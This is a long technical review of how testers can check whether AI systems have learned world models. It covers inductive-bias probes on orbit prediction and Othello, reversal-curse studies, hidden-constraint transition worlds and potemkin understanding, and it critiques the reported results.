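$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

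For 50 attempts, $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, this is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't act at random. A tester who can't see the policy's probabilities also has to repeat each question enough times to tell which first move is more common, which adds an error the formula doesn't include.

The extension to hidden states is odder, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blindfolded walker who wanders the corridor at random will eventually have tried to move right from room 2 ten times, and the number of successes will follow the same distribution as before. The walker can therefore achieve the goal without knowing where room 2 is. Only the choice of first move matters, and to get it right the walker needs to know the probability but not their own location.

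This depends on the goals referring to the true states, so the walker can succeed without knowing that it has, and on their having no time limit, so it can wander for as long as it needs. Cifuentes shows that an agent may not need to know the underlying world if its goals refer only to what it can observe, and suggests that the theorem might fail if speed mattered. Observable goals and time limits are both common in practice. A delivery robot has to recognise the right door and arrive on time, so the theorem for hidden states shows little about what such a robot must have learned.

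A third result is more useful for testing. The original either-or goals are very long when written out. For example, "at most 25 successes in 50 attempts" covers more than 500 trillion different orders of success and failure. Cifuentes replaces these goals with ones that have only two options, such as one slip or $s$ successful moves in a row. Richens and colleagues had already used this kind of goal in their experiment, but Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than in the original bound.

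On the slippery floor, a slip has probability 0.1 and $s$ successes in a row have probability $0.9^s$, which is 0.109 for 21 successes and 0.098 for 22. A perfect agent will therefore prefer the run of successes when $s$ is at most 21 and the single slip when $s$ is 22 or more. The tester can work out from that switch alone that the probability of a slip is between about 0.0996 and 0.1027. Finding the switch among the first 32 values of $s$ takes about five questions if the tester halves the range each time.

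### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat controlling the temperature of a room. Judging by its title, the theorem seems to establish what Richens and colleagues later set out to prove, and people often cite it as a reason to think that successful agents must have world models.

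Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows much less. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed rule as a model, with the regulator's actions standing for the states. But the rule may assign the same action to every state. If a cellar stays at 12°C without heating, a heater that is always off regulates it perfectly. By this definition the heater is a model of the cellar, even though nobody could use it to predict what would happen if someone opened the door.

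The theorem by Richens and colleagues rules out this case because it requires success at many different goals. A heater that is always off will fail if one of the goals is to make the cellar warmer. A tester who wants to infer a model from good performance should therefore vary the goal, since success at a single task may need only one fixed response.

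## Testing what the system infers from a few new examples

A tester can also vary the task by giving the system a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, too few to settle what the rule is, and seeing how it generalizes. Suppose a tester tells a corridor model that the walk RLR is "red" and the walk RRRRLL is "blue". The first ends in room 2 and the second in room 3. The tester then asks about RRL, which also ends in room 2. A model that goes by the final room will answer "red", while one that goes by the last move will answer "blue", because RRL and RRRRLL both end with L.

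A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to adopt when a few examples fit several. Every useful learner has one. If all ways of colouring the walks were equally likely, you could infer nothing about one walk's colour from the colours of two others, and any method of guessing would be right half the time. David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem generalizes this by showing that no learner beats any other when averaged over every possible rule. A learner does better than chance only where the world follows the patterns the learner tends to adopt, so its guesses are evidence of what those patterns are.

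*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes an early use of this idea on the language model RoBERTa. The researchers trained it further on two classes of sentences that either a simple grammatical rule or a simple surface rule could tell apart, then checked which rule it had adopted. They also mixed in examples that fitted only the grammatical rule and measured how many it took to change RoBERTa's preference. They concluded that a model can acquire a preference for grammatical rules from its original training, but only with abundant data.

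### The procedure and its two scores

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned the idea into a test for world models. Three of them had also worked on the Manhattan study. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate world model, a rule $\phi$ that gives the state $\phi(x)$ for every input $x$.
2. Make many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. For yes-or-no answers, toss a coin for each state.
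3. Train a separate copy of the system on each dataset. Training an already trained model further is known as fine-tuning.
4. Ask all the copies about the same new inputs, and compare each copy's answers to pairs of inputs.

The tester does not mark the answers right or wrong, because a few examples leave many answers open. What matters is which inputs the system treats alike. Let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the answer to input $x$ from the copy trained on dataset $D$. The two scores are

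$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) \ne \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big).$$

In the corridor, let the new inputs be R and RRL, which end in room 2, and RR and RRRL, which end in room 3. The training examples are RLR and RRRRLL again, with 0 and 1 in place of colours, so there are four possible datasets. A system that goes by the last move answers as follows:

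| Label of RLR (room 2) | Label of RRRRLL (room 3) | R | RRL | RR | RRRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

R and RRL share a room but get the same answer in only two of the four datasets, and so do RR and RRRL. The score for respecting state is therefore 0.5. In the other four pairs, the two inputs are from different rooms. R and RR always get the same answer, as do RRL and RRRL, while the remaining two pairs get different answers in half of the datasets. The score for distinguishing state is therefore 0.25.

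Even a system that goes by the room scores only 0.5 for distinguishing state, because the coin gives both rooms the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In this example, doubling both scores and subtracting 1 from the first has that effect:

| How the system answers | Respecting, rescaled | Distinguishing, rescaled |
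|---|---|---|
| By the room | 1 | 1 |
| By the last move | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A coin toss for every walk | 0 | 1 |

As with the compression and distinction tests, a tester needs both scores.

When the answers are numbers, the tester measures how much the system's answers to two inputs typically differ, and compares this with the typical difference for a reference learner that sees the true state. If the system relies on the same state, inputs that get similar answers from the reference learner should also get similar answers from the system.

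### Orbits without a law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This predicted the planets' positions very well but did not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between two bodies of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would take the same step. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the sequences of positions. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about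 a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

The team then fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The answers were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities in Newton's theory. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

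They also tested force directly. After fine-tuning on the planets of our own solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points, the model predicted the other forces badly. They next fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems, and used a program that searches for short formulas to find one that fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples:

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
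|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of the five formulas resembles Newton's law, and three do not include distance. Vafa and colleagues say the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model, so these results are better evidence that no short formula describes those predictions than that the network contains five laws.

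A reference learner that looked up the two cases with the most similar true states recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the examples were sufficient for a learner that had the state. But this learner was given the masses, which the transformer did not receive, and a planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying the force at two moments in every test system. Since $Fr^2 = Gm_1m_2$, one force value and the distance determine the product of the masses. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which visibly move, and the results were just as poor.

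Fine-tuning requires more access than most companies give, but a tester can put the examples in a prompt instead. The team did this with three models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from a solar system and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values without being told that they were forces. Most results were poor. The models had read a great deal of physics, so the results are better evidence of whether they recognised an unlabelled force than of whether they knew Newton's law.

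### Corridors and Othello boards

The same study used a corridor almost identical to the one in this report's examples, with two to five positions and an extra move for staying put. It also used Othello, with networks trained on 20 million games. All the networks chose legal moves every time in the five-position corridor and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives the rescaled scores for three of the five types of network. "Untrained" means the network learned the small datasets from scratch, and "pretrained" means it had first learned to predict moves. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of what it has read, and Mamba-2 is a newer design that does the same.

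| Network | Corridor, respecting | Corridor, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.244 | 0.785 | 0.468 | 0.896 |
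| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

In the corridor, pretraining helped every network respect state, but the scores fell as the corridor grew longer. The transformer did worst. In Othello, pretraining did not improve the transformer on either measure, and it made the other networks better at respecting state but worse at distinguishing it.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, which is all that next-move prediction rewards. The pretrained transformer scored 0.458 for distinguishing two different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.625 when the legal moves differed. All five networks showed such a gap, in both the corridor and Othello. When the team fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

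Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways. In the corridor, the three middle rooms share their legal moves and are also close together, so a network that confused neighbouring rooms would show the same gap. A tester could check for this by comparing pairs of rooms that are equally far apart, such as the pair 1 and 2 with the pair 2 and 3.

### When the scores and the new tasks disagree

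The team also trained the networks on three questions about Othello boards: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. Pretraining clearly helped the transformer, although a tester who looked only at the two scores would have expected no improvement. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first question, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third.

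Vafa and colleagues nevertheless report that networks with better scores did better on these questions. They combine the scores into the ratio

$$\frac{\text{respecting}}{1 - \text{distinguishing}}$$

and give correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives almost the same numbers with a minus sign, so networks with higher ratios were less accurate. One untrained network with a ratio of about 23 has a large influence, but the correlations are also negative among the five pretrained networks alone. The score for respecting state does better by itself. Across the ten networks, its correlations with accuracy are positive, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

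The way the test assigns labels may explain the trouble with distinguishing state. The tester labels each board by coin toss, so two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels. A system therefore gets full marks only if it treats nearly identical boards as unrelated. Someone who knows Othello well might reasonably guess that similar boards have similar labels. They would lose marks for this, although the same assumption helps with questions about which colour has more discs. The general version of the test lets the tester allow only functions that vary smoothly with the state, which would be fairer for Othello.

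The scores also depend on the number of examples. When the number per dataset rose from ten to 500, the pretrained transformer's score for respecting state fell from 0.862 to 0.578, while its score for distinguishing state rose from 0.363 to 0.853. A tester should report results for several dataset sizes and compare each with the result from the same network trained from scratch.

### Three missing assumptions

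*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because its design lacked three simple assumptions about the physical world.

**Spatial smoothness** requires nearby places to have similar representations. The transformer began with a random list of numbers for each of its 7,000 bins, so it had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the released model and found that the best linear prediction of a bin's position from its numbers had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. With positions predicted this way, a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. In experiments with simple waves, ten times as many bins required about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. The remedy is to use fewer bins or to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

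The model forecast orbits extremely well, so it must have recovered accurate positions somewhere, perhaps in later layers or in a form that a linear reading misses. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, a force that depends on distance.

Predictions should be spatially stable, meaning that they survive small errors. When a network writes a planet's coordinates as ordinary numbers and continues from its own output, its errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this by rounding each prediction to an allowed value, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct errors. With a moderate amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate orbits than bins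 at every dataset size they tried.

**Temporal locality.** The near future should depend on the recent past. If $\vec{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is a short interval, Newton's theory gives approximately

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\, \frac{\vec{r}_t}{\lVert \vec{r}_t \rVert^3},$$

where $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. Two positions are enough, whereas a standard transformer can use hundreds.

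With the first two assumptions in place, Liu and colleagues varied the context length, the number of past positions the network could use. They trained linear probes to read two sets of quantities from its internal activity:

| Context length | Force (Newton) | Size and shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | $R^2 \approx 0.999$ | $R^2 \approx 0.9$ |
| 100 positions | $R^2 \approx 0.9$ | $R^2 \approx 0.998$ |

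With a long context, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the whole path and continues along it, while with a short context it computes the force. The long-context (Keplerian) network predicted orbits more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A network that predicts better has therefore not necessarily learned the more fundamental theory.

In these experiments, every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so two positions were enough. The original data was harder because its suns differed in mass. In that case, the network needs at least a third position to infer how strongly the planet is pulled. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not test whether their improved networks learn forces from a few examples.

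In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind and kept the bins. They fine-tuned transformers of about the original size on 25 force values per orbit, then measured how closely the predicted and true forces agreed in direction, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The ordinary model averaged 0.337. A model that used positions relative to the star, and had also learned to predict how its internal state for each body would change, averaged 0.544. It did better than the ordinary model in 13 of 16 cases, though the team trained only one copy of each model for this comparison. A model with a different design predicted orbits more accurately in the standard test but was worse at learning forces.

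### A correct model in another form

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post on the Keplerian result, Liu argues that "world models are not unique". People, for example, can predict where a ball will land without calculating forces. If the only task is predicting planetary orbits, ellipses and forces both work, and a tester has no reason to require one over the other. A wider range of tasks would distinguish them, because ellipses don't help predict chaotic motion.

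This is a serious difficulty for the orbit test. In the yes-or-no version, only the grouping of inputs into states matters, not how a system describes each state. In the orbit version, however, the answers were linear functions of Newton's quantities. If the sun's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and where it is on that ellipse, and vice versa, so the two descriptions carry the same information. But a function that is simple in one description can be complicated in the other. A system that represents orbits as ellipses may therefore guess badly from a few examples even if its model of the orbits is correct.

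*JEPA-Anything* (2026) gives an example of physical knowledge that a test for forces could miss. The network learned from simulated positions and velocities without any physical labels. In one run, the frequencies of its internal patterns varied with orbit size to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law.

The tester should therefore try several candidate models and include datasets based on the size and shape of the ellipse. Disturbances can also show whether a system uses Kepler's ellipses or Newton's laws. If a passing star knocks a planet onto a new path, a system that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions will mix the old orbit with the new one, whereas a system that uses the last two positions and the force should recover almost at once.

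Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the tester to supply a candidate model. The method can show that a system does not use that model, but it cannot find the model the system does use.

### Whether fine-tuning hides what the model knew

Fine-tuning changes the network being tested. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why the orbit model seemed not to have learned gravity. In their replication, a linear probe on the unchanged network predicted forces that correlated above 0.90 with the true ones, even on unfamiliar orbits. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. The deeper layers had changed a great deal, losing information about speed and distance and relying on constants such as mass. This fits the formulas from the original study, most of which contained a mass but no distance.

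Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. In a simulated supernova, Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning produced accurate energy values from a network that had failed to learn to predict the explosion.

However, *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) cites studies suggesting that fine-tuning may only put "thin wrappers" around what a network has already learned, in which case the network's guesses would still reflect its earlier training. In the Othello experiments, increasing fine-tuning from 50 to 500 steps hardly changed the transformer's scores, so longer training was not steadily destroying what the scores measured. The damage in the orbit experiment may depend on the task or the training settings.

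A successful probe is not conclusive either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They gave a planner the exact state but added errors to its rule for predicting the next state. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the planner performed worse.

A tester who suspects that fine-tuning damaged the network can keep the original output layer and check whether each fine-tuned copy still predicts orbits. If the orbit predictions have also become much worse, fine-tuning may have caused the poor force predictions. A tester without access to the weights can put the same examples in a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

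## Testing whether the system draws consequences it was never told

When the facts a system has learned completely settle a further fact, a tester can mark the system's answer right or wrong. A few examples of an unfamiliar rule don't allow this, because they leave many answers open. Suppose a system has learned that R leads from room 2 to room 3 and that L always undoes R. It follows that L leads from room 3 to room 2. If the training data never included this fact, the system can't have memorized it, so a right answer is evidence that the system combined the two facts it had learned.

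### Reading a fact backwards

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested one of the simplest consequences of a fact, that if A is B, then B is A. They trained GPT-3 further on made-up facts about fictional people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Thirty facts always gave the name first and thirty always gave the description first, each in 30 wordings. For facts trained with the description first, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts trained with the name first, it supplied the description 50.0% of the time and the name 0% of the time. In that last test, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

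The models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so they had the logic but failed to apply it to facts stored in their weights.

The same researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. This comparison is harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know which facts GPT-4 had read in which order. The model may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

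Some reversals are not valid consequences. "Dogs are mammals" does not imply that mammals are dogs, and a question about someone's child has several right answers if the person has several children. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a test that merely swaps the two terms may reward a system for reversing too much.

### Why it happens, and what a cure shows

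A standard language model learns by predicting the next token, so a sentence that puts a name before a description trains it to produce the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated word order from meaning in a controlled experiment and attributed reversal failures to word order, not to an inability to understand inverse relations.

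In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early fix, which was to train on every text backwards as well, keeping names intact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". This raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversed facts. They say such sentences add no information about how people are related. That is true of the sentence about Alice's name, but they also suggest "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which, combined with "Alice's husband is Bob", practically states that Bob's wife is Alice.

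Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training that hides words anywhere in a sentence and makes the model fill them in. On the invented celebrities, two models trained this way scored 86.4% and 45.0% in reverse. When the training never hid the names, both scored 0%, so the models needed training in predicting names from the words that followed them. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse were also far apart, as if stored separately. The probes could detect only linear connections, so the two may still be linked in another way. But a tester can't assume that a system that answers correctly in both directions stores one fact and infers the other from it.

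### Reversal in recent models

Recent models do much better on real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, questioned 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check first whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name or date. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones about the facts it had stored. When it could reason at length before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

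Because these facts are real, the training data may include some of them in both orders, so the small gap is weak evidence of inference. Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and concluded that models know the association in both directions. But a model given four bands can also answer by recalling where each played its first concert and picking the one that matches, which uses only the forward direction.

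Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, observed a model doing something similar without a list of options to choose from. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then rewarded it for reasoning its way to correct answers. Asked who had swum with the Kraken, it went through the names it had learned, recalled each person's description and rejected those that didn't fit. It did better this way than when it answered immediately, but still far worse than a model with all the facts in its prompt. It often made mistakes when checking candidates, and it could find the right name only if that name came up in its reasoning.

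The same training worked much better on inferences that chain facts together, such as concluding that dogs are warm-blooded because dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. On these, the model did about as well as one with the facts in its prompt. The improvement carried over to a second set of facts that the model had not been trained to reason about. Testers should therefore report results for simple reversals and chains of facts separately.

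### Worlds with a hidden constraint

Wording and fame can confound tests that use facts about celebrities. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, avoided this problem by building worlds of 1,024 numbered states. They randomly chose where each action led, subject to one constraint that they never told the model. In one world, for example, L always undid R. They left 10% of one action's transitions out of the training data, choosing only transitions that could be deduced from the remaining ones and the constraint.

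They then trained models on the same paths in two ways. Suppose a path starts in state 7, moves L to state 4 and moves L again to state 9. In next-state training, the model is given "7, L, 4, L" and has to predict 9. In compositional training, it is given only "7, L, L" and has to predict 9, so it must infer the effect of the first move. Both models also have to predict 4 after "7, L". Each test question gives one state and one action, so neither model has to combine moves.

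The table shows how many held-out transitions the models got right, averaged over four types of network.

| Constraint | Meaning | Compositional | Next-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | One action undoes another | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| Commutative | The order of two actions makes no difference | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| Composition | One action equals two others in succession | 88.8% | 0.1% |
| Periodicity | Repeating an action four times leads back to the start | 0.0% | 0.1% |
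| Copy | Two actions do the same thing | 100% | 100% |

On the first three constraints, models with compositional training averaged 96% and those with next-state training averaged under 1%. Both kinds of model had learned the transitions in their training data perfectly. When next-state models got a held-out transition wrong, 64% of their answers were the place another action would have led to, as if the two actions were the same. In the training data, the two actions led to different places from almost every state.

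Consequences also took much longer to learn than facts. In the inverse world, transformers trained compositionally got every transition in the training data right by step 1,200, but took about 16,000 steps to get half the held-out ones right. A failure early in training is therefore poor evidence about what the system will infer later.

### Why hiding the middle state helps

Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a simple linear model, which gave much the same results as the larger networks. The model represents each state $s$ by a vector $x_s$ and each action $a$ by a matrix $M_a$. Another matrix $U$ converts the product $M_a x_s$ into a score for every possible next state, so the prediction is $U M_a x_s$.

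Let $a(u)$ be the state that action $a$ leads to from $u$. Compositional training has to give the same answer to two questions: where $a$ and then $b$ lead from $u$, and where $b$ leads from $a(u)$. It therefore fits $U M_b M_a x_u$ and $U M_b x_{a(u)}$ to the same target, which encourages

$$M_a x_u = x_{a(u)}.$$

In words, the vector the model computes after a move becomes the vector of the state it has reached. If this holds exactly for every transition in the training data, the held-out ones follow:

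1. Every path in the data that goes out by L and back by R gives $M_R M_L x_u = x_u$.
2. The linear model's vectors have only 32 dimensions, and there are far more than 32 such starting states. Their vectors will almost always point in enough different directions to force $M_R M_L = I$, where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing.
3. Suppose the data show that L leads from $t$ to $s$, but not that R leads from $s$ to $t$. Then $x_s = M_L x_t$, and so $M_R x_s = M_R M_L x_t = x_t$.

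The model arrives at the vector for $t$ without having seen the transition.

Next-state training fits only the product $U M_a x_s$. If we replace every $M_a$ by $G M_a$ and $U$ by $U G^{-1}$, where $G$ is any invertible matrix, the predictions stay the same because $U G^{-1} G M_a x_s = U M_a x_s$, but $M_R M_L$ will generally no longer equal $I$. The training therefore does not favour the version in which L undoes R.

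The trained models fit this account. In the inverse world, the cosine between $M_a x_u$ and $x_{a(u)}$ averaged 0.89 after compositional training and 0.00 after next-state training. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

### The failure on periodicity

Models failed to learn periodicity, the rule that four quarter turns lead back to the start, even with paths of eight moves and ten times as much training. But each of these worlds also contained a second action that shuffled the states arbitrarily. When Detkov and Thomson replaced it with an action that left every state where it was, transformers recovered 99.3% of the held-out transitions. The replacement gave no clue to the answers, which still depended on the four-step cycle, so the earlier failure does not show that transformers cannot learn this rule.

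The second action matters because the missing transition is the repeated action's only way out of one state and its only way into another. Without some other action, the model is never trained to start from the first state or to predict the second. A second action that shuffles the states arbitrarily provides this training but makes it very hard to find vectors that work for both actions. The inverse constraint failed for the same reason when only an arbitrary third action led out of the first state and into the second. A tester should therefore try a constraint in several worlds before deciding that a system can't learn it.

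### Rooms, homes and families

Detkov and Thomson next trained models on images from simulated rooms, where an agent could step left, right, forward or back. A model might pick the right next view just because it looked like the current one. As a control, they wrote a program that shifted the current image and chose the closest match. This program was right 41% of the time for inverse moves and 44% for commutative ones. Next-state models did only slightly better, at 50% and 51%, while compositional models scored 83% and 93%. In a test on 12 scanned real homes, which used a much larger model and included turns as well as steps, compositional training reached 66% and next-state training 13%.

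The inferences also affected planning. The researchers set goals for which every shortest route included a held-out transition. Across several worlds and planning methods, planners took a shortest route 78% of the time with compositional models and 13% with next-state models. In a scanned home, a planner that searched a next-state model failed to reach 40% of the goals. A planner that used only transitions from the training data failed to reach 4%, so planning with wrong inferences was less reliable than planning with none.

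For language models, the team wrote articles about up to 4,086 renamed people. A next-state article might say that Charity Hopkins's mother was Sophie Lane, "whose father was Andrew Ling". A compositional article would instead say that "Charity Hopkins's mother's father was Andrew Ling". The test question asks for Hopkins's maternal grandfather. Models with 4 to 14 billion parameters averaged 81% on such questions after compositional articles and 0% after next-state ones.

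The 81% is weaker evidence of inference than it seems, because "mother's father" and "maternal grandfather" mean the same thing, so the model needs only to connect two phrases. Detkov and Thomson recognised the problem and removed such shortcuts from one of their numbered worlds. The score there fell from 92% to 50% with compositional training and stayed at 0% with next-state training. They didn't report the same control for the articles. The 0% result with articles is more striking, because those articles also gave the answer, in a single sentence.

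No language model learned to infer children from parents. Parents in the data had 2.5 children on average, so going from a person to a parent and back to a child often led to a sibling. In an artificial family tree where every parent had one child, a compositional transformer recovered 99% of the held-out facts. When one parent in ten had a second child, it recovered 63%.

### How many steps an inference takes

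Some consequences follow only from other consequences. Detkov and Thomson define a transition's proof depth as the number of rounds of inference needed to derive it. Suppose moves forward (F) and right (R) can be made in either order with the same result. In the data, F leads from state 1 to state 0, R from 0 to 2, and R from 1 to 3. Going forward and then right from 1 ends in 2, so going right and then forward must end there too. Since R leads from 1 to 3, F must lead from 3 to 2. This transition has depth one. If the data omitted one of the three original transitions and the model first had to infer it from others, the depth would be two.

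After compositional training on paths of two moves, the model recovered 95% of transitions at depth one, 49% at depth two, 15% at depth three and 5% at depth four. If the second inference had been as reliable as the first, we would expect about $0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 90\%$ at depth two. Training on paths of three moves raised the score at depth two by 43 points. An average score can hide this drop with depth if most of the test questions require only one step.

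The order in which the models learned suggests that they built one inference on another. Only 3% of their correct answers to deeper questions came before they had got the necessary intermediate answers right. When the dependencies between transitions were shuffled but their timing was kept, the figure was 11%.

### Explaining a concept and applying it

A definition has consequences as well. Anyone who knows that an ABAB verse rhymes its first line with its third and its second with its fourth can work out whether a given verse is ABAB. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* found that models often define a concept correctly and then misapply it. It also proposes that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions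 expose the mistake.

Let $f(x)$ be 1 if someone's interpretation of a concept accepts example $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the interpretations that people have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if it is a smallest set such that

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \text{imply} \quad f = f^*.$$

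A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in $S$ correctly but still has the wrong interpretation. In that case, an exam written for people can't show whether the model understands, because the model can go wrong in ways that people don't.

In the experiment, models first had to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, produce its own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

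| Task | Published rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing scores 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. The complaint is fair for classification, but the post also halves the other two rates, which the researchers hadn't doubled.

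The post's better objection is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. The researchers say people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes the models made, but they offer examples rather than a measured human score. They also tried adding correct classifications to the keystone, which helped only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time would do that in only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of cases.

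Another part of the study checks whether models contradict themselves, which requires no answer key. A model produces an example or a non-example of a concept, then classifies it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. The test is easy to repeat on newer models, but a system that consistently misunderstands a concept will pass it.

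### Changing the rules

A tester can also keep a familiar task and change a rule behind it. For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in ordinary arithmetic but 62 in base 9, where each column carries at nine. A system that recites familiar sums will tend to say 61. To get 62, a system only has to work out what follows from a different assumption. It doesn't have to give up a belief, as models did when Sokol and colleagues pressed them to accept that the Earth is flat.

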